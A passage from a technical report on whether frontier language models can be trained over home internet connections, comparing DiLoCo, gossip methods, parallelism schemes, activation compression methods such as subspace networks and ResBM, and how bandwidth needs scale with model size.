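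That penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues also tested intervals of up to 300 steps between exchanges. The loss rose with the interval, but less for larger models. Exchanging after every step was the exception and gave the worst results. The comparison between methods also held when they trained models on up to 16 times as much text, with up to four replicas.

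Results from the two largest models give reason for caution about the trend. Formulas fitted separately for each number of replicas imply that DiLoCo with four replicas should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters. At 10 billion, its loss was still 0.29 percent higher than ordinary training's, a wider gap than at 4 billion. The researchers didn't tune the settings directly at these sizes, which may explain the result.

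### From eight replicas to 10,000

According to Epoch AI's summary of these results, a developer with eight replicas needs about 1.5 times as much computation as a developer with one to get an equally good model. This is close to the middle of the range in the table. Charles and colleagues' single formula for all model sizes and replica counts gives 1.6.

Epoch AI estimates that training with 10,000 replicas would take about 6 times as much computation as training with one. The estimate assumes that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the computation needed by 1.5. Going from one replica to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6. The combined formula would give almost 9. Epoch AI calls its figure naive, and nobody has tested it. The largest number of replicas in the data is less than a thousandth of 10,000.

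Results with more replicas suggest that the computation needed to reach a given loss can rise faster than Epoch AI's rule predicts. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) trained a 134-million-parameter model using DiLoCo with an exchange every 30 steps. The loss was 3.30 with eight replicas, 3.40 with 16 and 3.53 with 32, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training. By the conversion above, going from eight replicas to 32 would multiply the computation needed by roughly 4, whereas Epoch AI's rule predicts 1.3. The estimate is rough because the conversion comes from different training text.

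This run was also unusually short, at about 1,300 steps, so the replicas exchanged their changes only 43 times. When a model of 551 million parameters was trained for four times as many steps, its loss was only slightly higher with 16 replicas (2.67) than with eight (2.64).

Batch size is another reason to doubt a simple extrapolation. In Charles and colleagues' formula, the best total batch size grows with about the cube root of the number of replicas. Going from eight replicas to 10,000 would make the total batch about 11 times larger, so each replica's share would shrink to less than a hundredth of its earlier size. The gradients behind each local step would become much noisier, and experiments with eight replicas don't show how DiLoCo performs under those conditions.

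However, the quality loss depends on the number of copies of the model, and many machines can share one copy. If 1,024 nodes shared each copy, as DeepSeek's GPUs did, 10,000 nodes would hold only about ten copies. A network that divides a large model this way could therefore stay near the range that researchers have tested.

### Exchanging with a few peers

In gossip methods, each replica exchanges data with only a few others instead of taking part in an all-reduce, and information spreads through the network over several rounds. In GASLoC, a version of DiLoCo developed by Cagnasso and colleagues, each replica finishes its local steps and then exchanges its full parameters with one or two partners, chosen at random each round.

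For a 551-million-parameter model with eight replicas and an exchange every 30 steps, GASLoC with two partners reached the same loss as DiLoCo, 2.64. With 16 replicas, GASLoC's loss was 2.72 and DiLoCo's was 2.67. Using two partners doesn't reduce the data each replica sends, because it sends two full copies, slightly more than an all-reduce requires. The advantage is that each replica waits only for its partners.

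*SPICE* builds on GASLoC, adding top-k selection and error feedback so that each replica can communicate with more partners. Its replicas send selected parameter values instead of changes to those values. Under gossip, replicas begin each round with different parameters, so a change calculated from one replica's starting point would give the wrong result when added to another's.

In the main tests of SPICE, each replica sent about 3 percent of its parameters to half of the other replicas after every step. For a model with 134 million parameters, the loss rose from 3.19 with eight replicas to 3.23 with 128. With GASLoC and two partners, it rose from 3.19 to 3.37. Ordinary training reached 3.17. For a model with 551 million parameters, SPICE's loss rose from 2.65 with eight replicas to 2.70 with 32. The researchers ran these tests in a simulator, so they could study 128 replicas without 128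 GPUs.

This is the best evidence so far that a large number of replicas need not ruin a model, but the traffic grows with the number of partners. With eight replicas, each one sends an eighth of the model per step, 14 times less than in an all-reduce. With 128 replicas, each one sends 3 percent of the model to each of 64 partners, or about two full copies in total. That is as much as in an ordinary all-reduce, and each replica must also send the positions of the entries.

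The largest SPICE test used eight replicas of a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Each replica sent 6 percent of its parameters to four partners. The loss was 2.368, compared with 2.362 for ordinary training, which sent about seven times as many parameter values. Because these replicas also exchanged data after every step, SPICE reduces communication much less than DiLoCo does. The tests also don't show whether SPICE would still tolerate many replicas if they trained locally for long periods between exchanges.

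### What remains of the 1.3 terabits per second

Finishing Epoch AI's example in 90 days with ordinary gradient averaging would require each replica to upload 1.3 terabits per second. The table shows this rate divided by the savings from different combinations of methods. These results account only for the volume of data and assume the replicas can send it continuously while they compute.

| Methods | Saving | Remaining upload per replica | Largest test of the combination |
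|---|---|---|---|
| 30 local steps | 30× | 43 Gbit/s | 10 billion parameters, 4 replicas |
| 30 local steps, 4-bit numbers | 240× | 5.4 Gbit/s | 4 billion parameters, 2 replicas |
| 100 local steps, 8-bit numbers | 400× | 3.3 Gbit/s | 10 billion parameters (INTELLECT-1) |
| 5% of parameters every 20 steps | 400× | 3.3 Gbit/s | 8.6 billion parameters (Pluralis-8B) |
| 500 local steps | 500× | 2.6 Gbit/s | 400 million parameters, 8 replicas |
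| 500 local steps, 4-bit numbers | 4,000× | 325 Mbit/s | None in these studies |

A 4,000-fold saving would cut the required speed to 325 megabits per second, almost exactly the upload speed of good home fiber. But the 4,000-fold figure comes from multiplying savings found in separate tests. The saving from taking 500 local steps between exchanges was measured on models of at most 400 million parameters, and the saving from 4-bit numbers was measured with more frequent exchanges. The combinations that developers have tested on models of several billion parameters would still require at least 3 gigabits per second.

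With SparseLoCo, replicas could exchange even less data, for example by sending 2-bit values for 3 percent of the entries every 100 steps. Each message would be about 290 gigabits. A replica would have 55 minutes to send it, which requires 89 megabits per second if it uploads the message once, to a relay. It would also have to download every other replica's message, at about 620 megabits per second with eight replicas and almost 9 gigabits per second with 100. The 72-billion-parameter Covenant run is the largest demonstration that local steps, top-k selection, low-bit numbers and error feedback work together, though this example's settings are not taken from it.

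Epoch AI expects that developers can combine these methods to train much larger models, though it acknowledges that many combinations are untested at scale and that some will fail. It estimates that using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of the entries would have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times as large over the same connections. This estimate omits the data needed to identify which entries were sent. Even a compact map with one bit per parameter would cut the gain to fourfold.

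There is evidence that the methods can interfere with one another. Top-k selection failed with DiLoCo's usual momentum, and overlap failed without fragments. Ajanthan and colleagues also found that DiLoCo did worse than other methods when they combined it with a pipeline whose stages update without waiting for one another.

The loss of quality also increases the bandwidth needed. If eight replicas need 1.5 times as much computation and the developer provides it through additional steps, finishing in the same 90 days requires about 490 megabits per second instead of 325. Larger batches could avoid some of this increase, since Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates them better than ordinary training does.

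All these figures assume that each replica has a single connection and holds the entire model. For a model of 671 billion parameters, DiLoCo's five numbers per parameter take up 13.4 terabytes at 32 bits each, which would fill the memory of 47 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs.

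## Splitting a model too large for one machine

No home machine could hold a whole frontier model, so developers would have to split each copy across many machines. Where they split it determines how much data the machines send one another and how often.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady et al., 2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter when all numbers have 32 bits: four for the parameter, four for its gradient, and eight for the two running averages that AdamW keeps. The table applies this count to two model sizes and to a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090. Contributors to Pluralis-8B, the 8.6-billion-parameter run that Avraham and colleagues describe, needed at least that much memory.

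| | 8 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 GB | 2.7 TB |
| Gradients | 32 GB | 2.7 TB |
| AdamW's running averages | 64 GB | 5.4 TB |
| Total | 128 GB | 10.7 TB |
| 24 GB cards needed | 6 | 448 |
| Cards needed with the averages in main memory | 3 | 224 |

These totals leave out activations, which also take up memory until the backward pass has used them. A 24-gigabyte card could hold at most 1.5 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. *Beyond Top-K* (Ramasinghe, 2025) puts the practical limit for an RTX 4090 at about 400 million. By the count above, a model of that size needs only 6.4 gigabytes, so careful software could probably fit a larger one.

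Developers can fit more of a model on each card. In the Pluralis-8B run, contributors kept AdamW's averages in the computer's main memory, which halves the memory needed on the card. Storing every number in 16 bits would also halve it, at some risk of making training unstable. With both measures, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 would still need 112 cards. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them must be in memory.

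A typical home graphics card can't hold a replica of even an 8-billion-parameter model, so home machines can't train a model that size with data parallelism alone, however fast their connections. DiLoCo needs even more memory, because it stores two extra numbers per parameter, which raises the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 24.

### Splits inside a layer

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, in which every token takes in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Tensor, expert and context parallelism split the work within these parts across machines, so the machines must communicate several times per layer.

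In tensor parallelism, the chips combine their partial results in each layer with one all-reduce after attention and another after the feed-forward network. The backward pass needs two more per layer. Pluralis-8B has 32 layers, so one forward and backward pass would take 128 all-reduces.

Suppose two home nodes with a latency of 100 milliseconds divided every layer this way. Even if both sent their complete partial results at the same moment, each all-reduce would take at least 100 milliseconds, so the 128 all-reduces in a pass would add at least 12.8 seconds of waiting. A ring of four nodes needs six rounds per all-reduce, which would raise the wait to 77 seconds. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and therefore needs 504 all-reduces, so two nodes would wait 50 seconds. Inside a server, where a message takes a few microseconds, the waiting for 128 all-reduces totals about a millisecond.

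Computing takes much less time than waiting. The Pluralis-8B run used about 250 trillion operations per sequence of 4,096 tokens. Two cards that each sustain 50 trillion operations per second would finish a sequence in 2.5 seconds, so waiting would take 84 percent of the time even with unlimited bandwidth.

Nodes could process many sequences together to spread the wait over more text, but their memory and bandwidth would then limit them. Each all-reduce combines as many numbers as a full set of activations, or 671 megabits per sequence at 32 bits per number. The 128 exchanges add up to 86 gigabits per sequence, which takes seven minutes to send at 200 megabits per second. Tensor parallelism over the internet is therefore too slow for small batches because of latency and for large batches because of bandwidth.

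Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks called experts. It places the experts on different machines. A small selector assigns each token to a few experts, so the token's activations must travel to those experts and the results must travel back. Both trips recur in the backward pass, which again makes four exchanges per layer. Engineers call each exchange an all-to-all because any machine may have tokens for any other.

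DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts and represents each token with 7,168 numbers. Even if each token visited only one other machine per layer, at 16 bits per number, a 4,096-token sequence would create 109 gigabits of traffic, which would take nine minutes to send at 200 megabits per second. DeepSeek had to limit this traffic even within its own data center, so it allowed each token to visit at most four servers per layer.

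Context parallelism divides a long text among machines. Attention compares tokens using two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so each machine needs those for the other machines' parts of the text. The machines usually broadcast them in every layer at every step (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam et al., 2026, *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*). Pluralis-8B has 2,048 keys and values per token and layer. If two machines split a text of 100,000 tokens to train it, each would send up to 105 gigabits in the forward pass alone, which would take almost nine minutes at 200 megabits per second. Its developers trained it on sequences of only 4,096 tokens, so they could avoid context parallelism.

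The table compares the number of exchanges for one forward and backward pass through a 32-layer model, assuming each exchange takes a single trip of 100 milliseconds.

| Method | What crosses the link | Exchanges | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results of both parts of every layer | 128 | 12.8 seconds |
| Expert parallelism, with experts in every layer | Tokens' activations on the way to experts and back | 128 | 12.8 seconds |
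| Context parallelism | Keys, values and their gradients | At least 64 | 6.4 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism with seven stages | Activations and their gradients at six boundaries | 12 | 1.2 seconds |

### Splits between layers

Pipeline parallelism needs the fewest exchanges because each stage sends data only after its last layer has finished. The latency of those exchanges also slows training less, since a stage can work on other sequences while a message is in transit. Avraham and colleagues therefore use only pipeline and data parallelism over the internet.

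The volume of data is still too large for home connections. In Pluralis-8B, sending the 671 megabits of uncompressed activations for one sequence across a boundary would take 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second. The actual run compressed this traffic, and contributors' median computing time was 0.28 seconds per batch, usually of one sequence. Without compression, each transfer would take 12 times as long as the computation, so the chips would be idle more than 90 percent of the time even if they computed and communicated simultaneously.

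In each step, a middle stage would upload 671 megabits in each direction for each of the 2,048 sequences. Fifteen nodes sharing that stage would need 15 minutes per step, or 21 months for the run's 60,000 steps. The ratio of computation to communication rises with model size because computation grows faster than the activations do, an effect known as the square-cube law.

However, once each pipeline stage holds a single layer, dividing the model further means splitting the layer itself. DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers have 11 billion parameters each on average. By the count above, one layer takes 176 gigabytes, or 88 if AdamW's averages are kept in main memory, far more than any consumer card holds. Llama 3 405B's layers average 3.2 billion parameters and would take 26 gigabytes each without the averages, slightly too much for a 24-gigabyte card.

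A participant with four to eight cards in one computer could hold one of DeepSeek-V3's layers and keep the traffic within that layer off the internet. People with a single card could join only if the layer's experts were split among different homes, which would bring back the all-to-all exchanges over the internet. For models of this size, pipeline parallelism is therefore more practical on small clusters than on individual home computers.

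### Why activations are harder to compress

Developers can shrink gradients a great deal by dropping or rounding entries, but the same techniques often fail for activations. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, attribute this to errors that build up as activations pass through the pipeline. Each stage after the first computes its output from activations that already contain compression errors, and compressing that output for the next stage adds more. By contrast, compression errors in gradients don't affect the calculation that produced the gradients, and they can cancel out when the replicas' separately computed gradients are averaged.

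Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Subspace Networks* that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers if the model's weights and activations are large enough. For example, if each boundary adds an error of 1 percent and the layers between boundaries enlarge existing errors by a fifth, the total error is 16 percent after eight boundaries and about 1,700 percent after 32. If the layers passed errors on unchanged, the totals would be 8 and 32 percent.

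Error feedback isn't an easy solution either, because it relies on every step updating the same parameters. Activations belong to a particular piece of text, and the next batch contains different text.

Ramasinghe and colleagues compared several compression methods on an eight-layer model. At 100-fold compression, neither top-k selection nor a low-rank approximation like PowerSGD's produced a model that learned properly. Rounding also failed, and it can't reach 100-fold compression because a 16-bit number can shrink at most 16-fold, to a single bit.

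An earlier method from the same company, Pluralis Research, drops the same columns from the whole grid of activations, so the remaining numbers keep their structure. Ramasinghe reports that it removed 90 percent of the traffic without harming the model. But at 80 megabits per second it only doubled training speed, which he considered not enough to compete with a data center.

### Subspace networks

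Subspace networks avoid the error instead of trying to keep it small, by relying on how layers pass on information. The model keeps a list of d numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to these numbers rather than replacing them. The activations at any boundary are therefore the token's starting numbers plus everything that earlier layers have added.

If all layers can add only certain kinds of lists, the sum must be of the same kind, and a few numbers are enough to describe it. The method works as follows:

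1. Before training, all machines receive the same k directions in the d-dimensional space of activations. The directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Together they form a matrix U with d rows and k columns.
2. All machines also receive a table with a fixed list of d numbers, t, for each token in the vocabulary.
3. During training, the last matrix in each part of a layer may produce only combinations of the k directions. These combinations make up the shared subspace.
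4. At a boundary, the sender subtracts t from the token's activations x and multiplies the remainder by U. It sends the resulting k coordinates and the token's number in the vocabulary.
5. The receiver multiplies the coordinates by the transpose of U and adds t, which it looks up in its own table.

In symbols, the sender transmits z = (x − t)U, and the receiver computes x = zUᵀ + t. This recovers x exactly because multiplying by U and then by Uᵀ leaves any list in the subspace unchanged.

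An example with d = 3 and k = 1 shows why. Suppose a token starts as (2, 5, 1), and layers may add only multiples of the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). After several layers, the activations are (8, 13, 1). The sender subtracts the starting numbers to get (6, 8, 0), calculates the coordinate 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10, and sends only that number. The receiver multiplies the direction by 10 to get (6, 8, 0), then adds the starting numbers to recover (8, 13, 1). If a layer had changed the third number, that change would have been lost.

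The backward pass uses the same matrix. Gradient components outside the subspace correspond to changes that the earlier layers can't make, so dropping them doesn't affect how those layers learn.

Pluralis-8B replaces the 5,120 numbers for each token with 51 coordinates and the token's number. This reduces a transfer from 671 megabits to about 7, which takes 0.03 seconds instead of 3.4 at 200 megabits per second.

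### What the constraint asks of the model

The receiver recovers exactly what the sender computed, but compression restricts the model that the sender can run. The restriction also applies to layers in the middle of a stage, whose output doesn't cross a link directly, because everything they add remains in the sum that the stage sends. In Pluralis-8B, the restriction applies to 26 of the 32 layers, all except those in the last stage.

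A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens can't be represented well in 51 dimensions, and Ramasinghe and colleagues found that forcing the tokens' starting numbers into the subspace hurt the model. They therefore fix the full starting numbers before training, and the model learns only what to add to them within the subspace. Every stage must store the table of fixed numbers, which takes up 2.6 gigabytes in Pluralis-8B.

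The original version also required a change to AdamW, which scales each parameter's update separately and would push the matrices out of the subspace. Ramasinghe and colleagues instead used a common scale for each row of one matrix and corrected the other after every step. They also let the subspace drift by updating it about every 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues later simplified this by writing each restricted matrix as a smaller trainable matrix multiplied by Uᵀ, which keeps its output in the subspace with any standard optimizer. The smaller matrices also reduce the trainable parameters from about 12 billion in an unrestricted model of the same shape to 8.6 billion.

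Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the constraint does little harm because ordinary training already pushes these matrices toward a few dominant directions. Janson and colleagues found a similar but much weaker pattern in the activations of a 150-million-parameter model. After they subtracted the tokens' starting numbers, about 250 of 1,024 dimensions contained 99 percent of the signal, which would justify roughly fourfold compression. Pluralis-8B keeps 1 percent of the dimensions, so its training has to adapt to a far smaller space than the 150-million-parameter model used without the constraint.

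### How much quality compression costs

In the original tests, subspace networks appeared to match uncompressed training. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a compressed 2-billion-parameter model for 12 hours over simulated links of 80 megabits per second. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 23.01, compared with 23.08 for an uncompressed model trained over links of 100 gigabits per second. The compressed model processed 592 tokens per second, compared with 603 for the uncompressed model over the fast links and only 36 without compression over the slow ones. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on GPUs in four regions of the world, connected at 60 to 350 megabits per second, and it learned as quickly as one trained within a single region.

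Two groups outside Pluralis have since found a clear drop in quality. Janson and colleagues, at universities in Montreal and Paris, trained models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters on equal amounts of text. For the largest model, split into four stages, the loss rose from 2.68 without compression to 3.05 with subspace networks, even though the compression was only eightfold.

Aboudib and colleagues tested subspace networks with Pluralis's published code, at about 100-fold compression and over emulated links with 80 megabits per second of bandwidth and 26 milliseconds of latency. In models of 2 billion and 3.5 billion parameters, the final loss was 0.40 to 0.45 higher than in uncompressed training, and the gap was still growing. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it was 49 to 57 percent higher. The researchers work at Macrocosmos, a company that uses their own method, ResBM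 (residual bottleneck model), in a decentralized training project.

Aboudib and colleagues suggest that the original tests were too short to reveal the problem, but this can't be the whole explanation. In one of those tests, a 640-million-parameter model reached a slightly better perplexity than its uncompressed counterpart after 12 billion tokens, whereas most of Aboudib and colleagues' runs used 5 billion. The groups also used different model designs and versions of the method. Both outside groups were promoting an alternative, but they agree that the method worsens results, and their uncompressed baselines make it possible to measure by how much.

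The Pluralis-8B run doesn't settle the disagreement, because Avraham and colleagues compared it with a reference model trained in a data center with the same subspace compression. The comparison measures the effects of slow and unreliable machines, but not any quality both models lost to compression.

### ResBM and learned compression

ResBM leaves the layers unrestricted and compresses only at the boundaries between stages. At the end of a stage, a small network called an encoder reduces the output of the last feed-forward network, for example from 4,096 numbers to 40. A decoder on the next machine expands the result again. Both are trained along with the rest of the model, so they learn to preserve whatever helps it predict text.

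An encoder and decoder alone would interrupt the running sum that normally connects all layers, and deep models are hard to train without this connection. ResBM therefore sends the first 40 numbers of the sum around the encoder and adds them to its output. On the other side, these numbers also bypass the decoder, and zeros fill the missing places in the sum. When Aboudib and colleagues removed this bypass from an eight-stage model, it barely learned under AdamW. The added networks increase the 2-billion-parameter model's size by 3.1 percent and its computation by 3.4 percent.

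With eight or more stages, ResBM's loss was 0.24 to 0.30 higher than with uncompressed training, and the gap stayed roughly constant. With fewer stages the gap was smaller, because the activations passed through fewer bottlenecks. Speed was much less of a problem. With 128-fold compression and links of 80 megabits per second, the 2-billion-parameter model processed 21,600 tokens per second, about as many as the uncompressed model processed with links of 10 gigabits per second. With the 80-megabit links, the uncompressed model processed only 220 tokens per second.

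The most relevant test copied the seven-stage layout of Pluralis-8B. After 11 billion tokens, loss was higher than the uncompressed model's by 0.15 for ResBM and 0.19 for subspace networks, so perplexity was 16 and 21 percent higher. If the uncompressed model's loss was about 3, the conversion used for DiLoCo implies that either method would need about three times the computation to match it. This estimate is rough because the conversion comes from different models and training text. The runs were also very short for models of this size, at little more than one token per parameter, and each used only one random starting point.

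A better optimizer can make up for the performance lost to compression, but a data center can use the same optimizer. Trained with Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, the 2-billion-parameter ResBM caught up with the uncompressed AdamW model within 17 billion tokens at 100-fold compression and 26 billion at 128-fold. Aboudib and colleagues found that it still lagged behind an uncompressed model trained with Muon.

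Milder compression harms model quality less. MAPL (Manifold Aware Projection Learning), proposed by Janson and colleagues, learns a separate subspace for each boundary instead of imposing one on the entire model. At eightfold compression of 16-bit numbers, the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 2.68 to 2.72 with four stages and to 2.73 with eight. In the Pluralis-8B example, the same compression would reduce each transfer to about 0.2 seconds at 200 megabits per second, slightly less than contributors' median computing time. However, Janson and colleagues did not test MAPL on slow links, and a real connection would need some spare capacity.

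Their results also show that accuracy can drop sharply even when loss rises only slightly. When they doubled the compression by replacing groups of numbers with entries from a shared codebook, the four-stage model's loss rose only to 2.76, but its average accuracy on four question-answering tests fell from 44.1 to 32.4 percent. On two of those tests, the model did about as well as random guessing.

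### Long texts and models that are already trained

Pluralis has extended the subspace idea to context parallelism. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that the keys and values in a trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model are concentrated in very few dimensions, so they let each machine send its keys and values as coordinates in a small subspace. To find this subspace, they first train the model for fewer than 500 steps on shorter texts without compression. Each machine can then rotate the subspace slightly to suit its part of the text, sending only one extra number to describe the rotation.

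They report that this removed over 95 percent of the traffic without slowing learning. Models with about a billion parameters, using texts of more than 100,000 tokens, trained as quickly over links of 300 megabits per second as over links of 100 gigabits per second. Long texts make this easier because the computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length, while the keys and values grow only in proportion to it, which leaves more time to send them. No outside group has tested this claim with a replication comparable to those for subspace networks.

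Subspace networks don't suit models already trained without the constraint. For such models, *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) returns to dropping activations, removing a random 95 percent at each boundary. Sender and receiver generate the same random pattern, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the positions of the remaining values. A separate group of machines occasionally processes text without dropping anything. Its gradients arrive 20 to 25 steps late, but they still show which directions of change are reliable, and the system uses them to filter noise out of the other machines' updates.

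The researchers adapted a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on data-center GPUs whose links they limited to 200 megabits per second. Combined with PowerSGD and Streaming DiLoCo between replicas, the method raised the speed from 1,100 to 46,500 tokens per second. They measured accuracy on tasks and did not report the loss. The model solved 34.1 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 37.8 percent after uncompressed training and 16.5 percent without the filter. It did better than the uncompressed model on programming tasks but worse on questions about long stories, where it scored 0.56 instead of 0.70. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the score on one programming test fell only from 38.4 to 37.2 percent of problems solved.

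The same study casts doubt on Pluralis's earlier column-dropping method, which had seemed harmless when training from scratch. When the method was used for adaptation at tenfold compression, the smaller model solved only 17 percent of the GSM8K problems. The researchers don't claim that their new system works for pretraining. Adaptation changes a model slowly and in relatively few directions, which is why late gradients remain useful. In pretraining the important directions keep shifting, and their analysis predicts no benefit from the new system.

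The table summarizes the 2026 results. Loss differences are relative to uncompressed training with the same optimizer.

| Method and tester | Parameters | Link speed | Compression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResBM, Macrocosmos | 2 and 3.5 billion | 80 Mbit/s, emulated | 100× | Loss 0.24–0.30 higher |
| Subspace networks, Macrocosmos | 2 and 3.5 billion | 80 Mbit/s, emulated | 100× | Loss 0.40–0.45 higher |
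| ResBM, Macrocosmos | 8.7 billion | 80 Mbit/s, emulated | About 100× | Loss 0.15 higher |
| Subspace networks, Macrocosmos | 8.6 billion | 80 Mbit/s, emulated | About 100× | Loss 0.19 higher |
| MAPL, universities | 1 billion | Not tested | 8× | Loss 0.04–0.05 higher |
| Context parallelism, Pluralis | About 1 billion | 300 Mbit/s | Over 20× | No slowdown in learning reported |
| Adaptation only, Pluralis | 1 to 8 billion | 200 Mbit/s, throttled | 20× | Accuracy close on most tasks |

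Much of this evidence comes from one company, Pluralis, which developed subspace networks, ran Pluralis-8B, and produced both the context-parallel and the adaptation results. Pluralis generally reported little or no loss of quality, whereas the two outside groups measured a loss for every method they tested at high compression. The outside groups' figures are the safer basis for judging a larger run. They suggest that home connections can carry a pipeline's traffic for models of about 8 billion parameters, but with a worse model or additional computation. None of these pretraining tests used a model larger than 9 billion parameters, less than a seventieth of DeepSeek-V3's size.

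## How the traffic grows as models grow

The fifth premise of the infeasibility argument, which Long disputes, is that communication becomes a bigger problem as models grow. Each side is right about a different quantity. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- Bits per exchange are what a node sends each time it communicates. For gradients, they grow in proportion to the number of parameters.
- Bits per unit of computation are what a node sends for each FLOP it performs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.
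- The bandwidth needed to finish on time is the upload speed at which a run of a given size meets a deadline.

A larger exchange is not a problem if the node also computes for longer between exchanges. Whether it computes for longer depends on how many nodes share the work.

### Why model size cancels out

Suppose each of R nodes holds a full replica of a model with N parameters. By the count that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) use in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. The nodes share a batch of B tokens equally, and each performs F FLOP per second:

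computing time = 6 × N × B ÷ (R × F)

In an all-reduce, each node sends almost twice the gradient. With b bits per parameter and an upload speed of W, this takes:

exchange time = 2 × b × N ÷ W

Dividing the second formula by the first gives:

exchange time ÷ computing time = b × F × R ÷ (3 × W × B)

N cancels out because a larger model increases the data each node sends and the computation it does in the same proportion. The data sent per FLOP is b × R ÷ (3 × B), which doesn't depend on model size either.

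For example, suppose 100 nodes each sustain 50 trillion FLOP per second, upload at 60 megabits per second, and exchange 32-bit gradients after every batch of 63 million tokens. With a model of 1 billion parameters, each step takes 76 seconds of computing and 18 minutes of exchanging. With 671 billion parameters, all used for every token, each step takes 14 hours of computing and 8.3 days of exchanging. In both cases, exchanging takes about 14 times as long as computing, so if the two don't overlap, the chips are idle 93 percent of the time.

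*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements that fit this result. In one test, 16 workers with 500-megabit connections each held a copy of the same four layers. Tripling the width of the layers, from 4,096 to 12,288 numbers per token, gave them nine times as many parameters. Computing a batch then took 8.1 times as long (273 minutes instead of 34), and exchanging the gradients took 9.1 times as long (25.5 minutes instead of 2.8). The exchange took 8 percent as long as the computation with the narrow layers and 9 percent as long with the wide ones.

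The formula also shows that faster chips and more replicas worsen the balance, while faster links and larger batches improve it. Larger models matter because they need more computation, which developers usually supply by adding nodes.

### How the needed bandwidth grows

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. Their result, called Chinchilla scaling, is that both should grow in about the same proportion, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found almost the same ratio, 20.6, in their own tests for *Power Lines*. Total computation therefore grows with the square of model size:

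total computation = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

A model ten times as large needs 100 times as much computation. Training it in the same time with nodes of the same speed takes 100 times as many nodes. The batch can't grow nearly as fast. Epoch AI assumes that batch size grows with the 0.3 power of the amount of text, so ten times as much text allows a batch only twice as large.

The larger run therefore takes five times as many steps in the same period, and each step exchanges a gradient ten times as large. Every node's connection has to be 50 times as fast. In general:

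needed bandwidth ∝ N × (N ÷ N^0.3) = N^1.7

Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet. The nodes computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges, which took 7 minutes each. If the exchanges could run during the computation, the connections would have 5.4 times the capacity they needed. But Epoch AI calculates that they could support a model only 2.7 times as large, because a larger run would use more computing power and leave less time between exchanges.

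Its estimate that shrinking messages to one-eighth their size would allow a model eight times as large does not include this effect. With an exponent of 1.7, the same reduction allows a model only 3.4 times as large, trained with about 12 times as much computation instead of 64 times.

The exponent is smaller if nodes share each replica. Suppose every node holds a slice of fixed size, such as 1 billion parameters. A larger model then has more slices, but each node's share of the gradient stays the same. The bandwidth each node needs rises only because steps take less time, and it grows as N^0.7, or fivefold for a model ten times as large. In measurements by Ryabinin and colleagues, the exchange for the wide layers fell from 25.5 minutes to 7.4 when each worker averaged only one of four pipeline stages instead of the whole model.

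The table applies both cases to three model sizes. Its figures are original calculations, not published results. They assume a 90-day run, nodes that sustain 50 trillion FLOP per second, and models that use every parameter for every token. The nodes exchange 32-bit gradients after every step and can send data while they compute. The batch sizes follow the 0.3 power, starting from DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens for a training set of 14.8 trillion.

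| | 10 billion parameters | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 200 billion tokens | 2 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Total computation | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Nodes | 31 | 3,100 | 310,000 |
| Batch | 17 million tokens | 35 million | 69 million |
| Time per step | 11 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Upload speed per node, whole model on each | 950 Mbit/s | 48 Gbit/s | 2.4 Tbit/s |
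| Upload speed per node, 1 billion parameters on each | 95 Mbit/s | 480 Mbit/s | 2.4 Gbit/s |

Compressing the exchanges and making them less frequent divides the figures in the last two rows by a constant. With the 400-fold saving of the Pluralis-8B settings, a node that holds the whole model still needs 6 gigabits per second at 1 trillion parameters, but a node that holds a slice of 1 billion parameters needs only 6 megabits per second, which almost any home connection can upload. The traffic from averaging is therefore manageable when many nodes share each replica, provided that the compression and the number of replicas don't harm the model too much. These nodes must also exchange activations, and that traffic grows differently with model size.

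### How large a batch can be

The 0.3 power is the least certain number in this calculation. Bergsma and colleagues describe the diminishing returns from larger batches with a formula for the text needed to reach a given loss:

text needed = minimum text × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

Dividing the text by the batch gives the number of steps. For five batch sizes, the formula implies:

| Batch, relative to the critical batch | Text, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
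|---|---|---|
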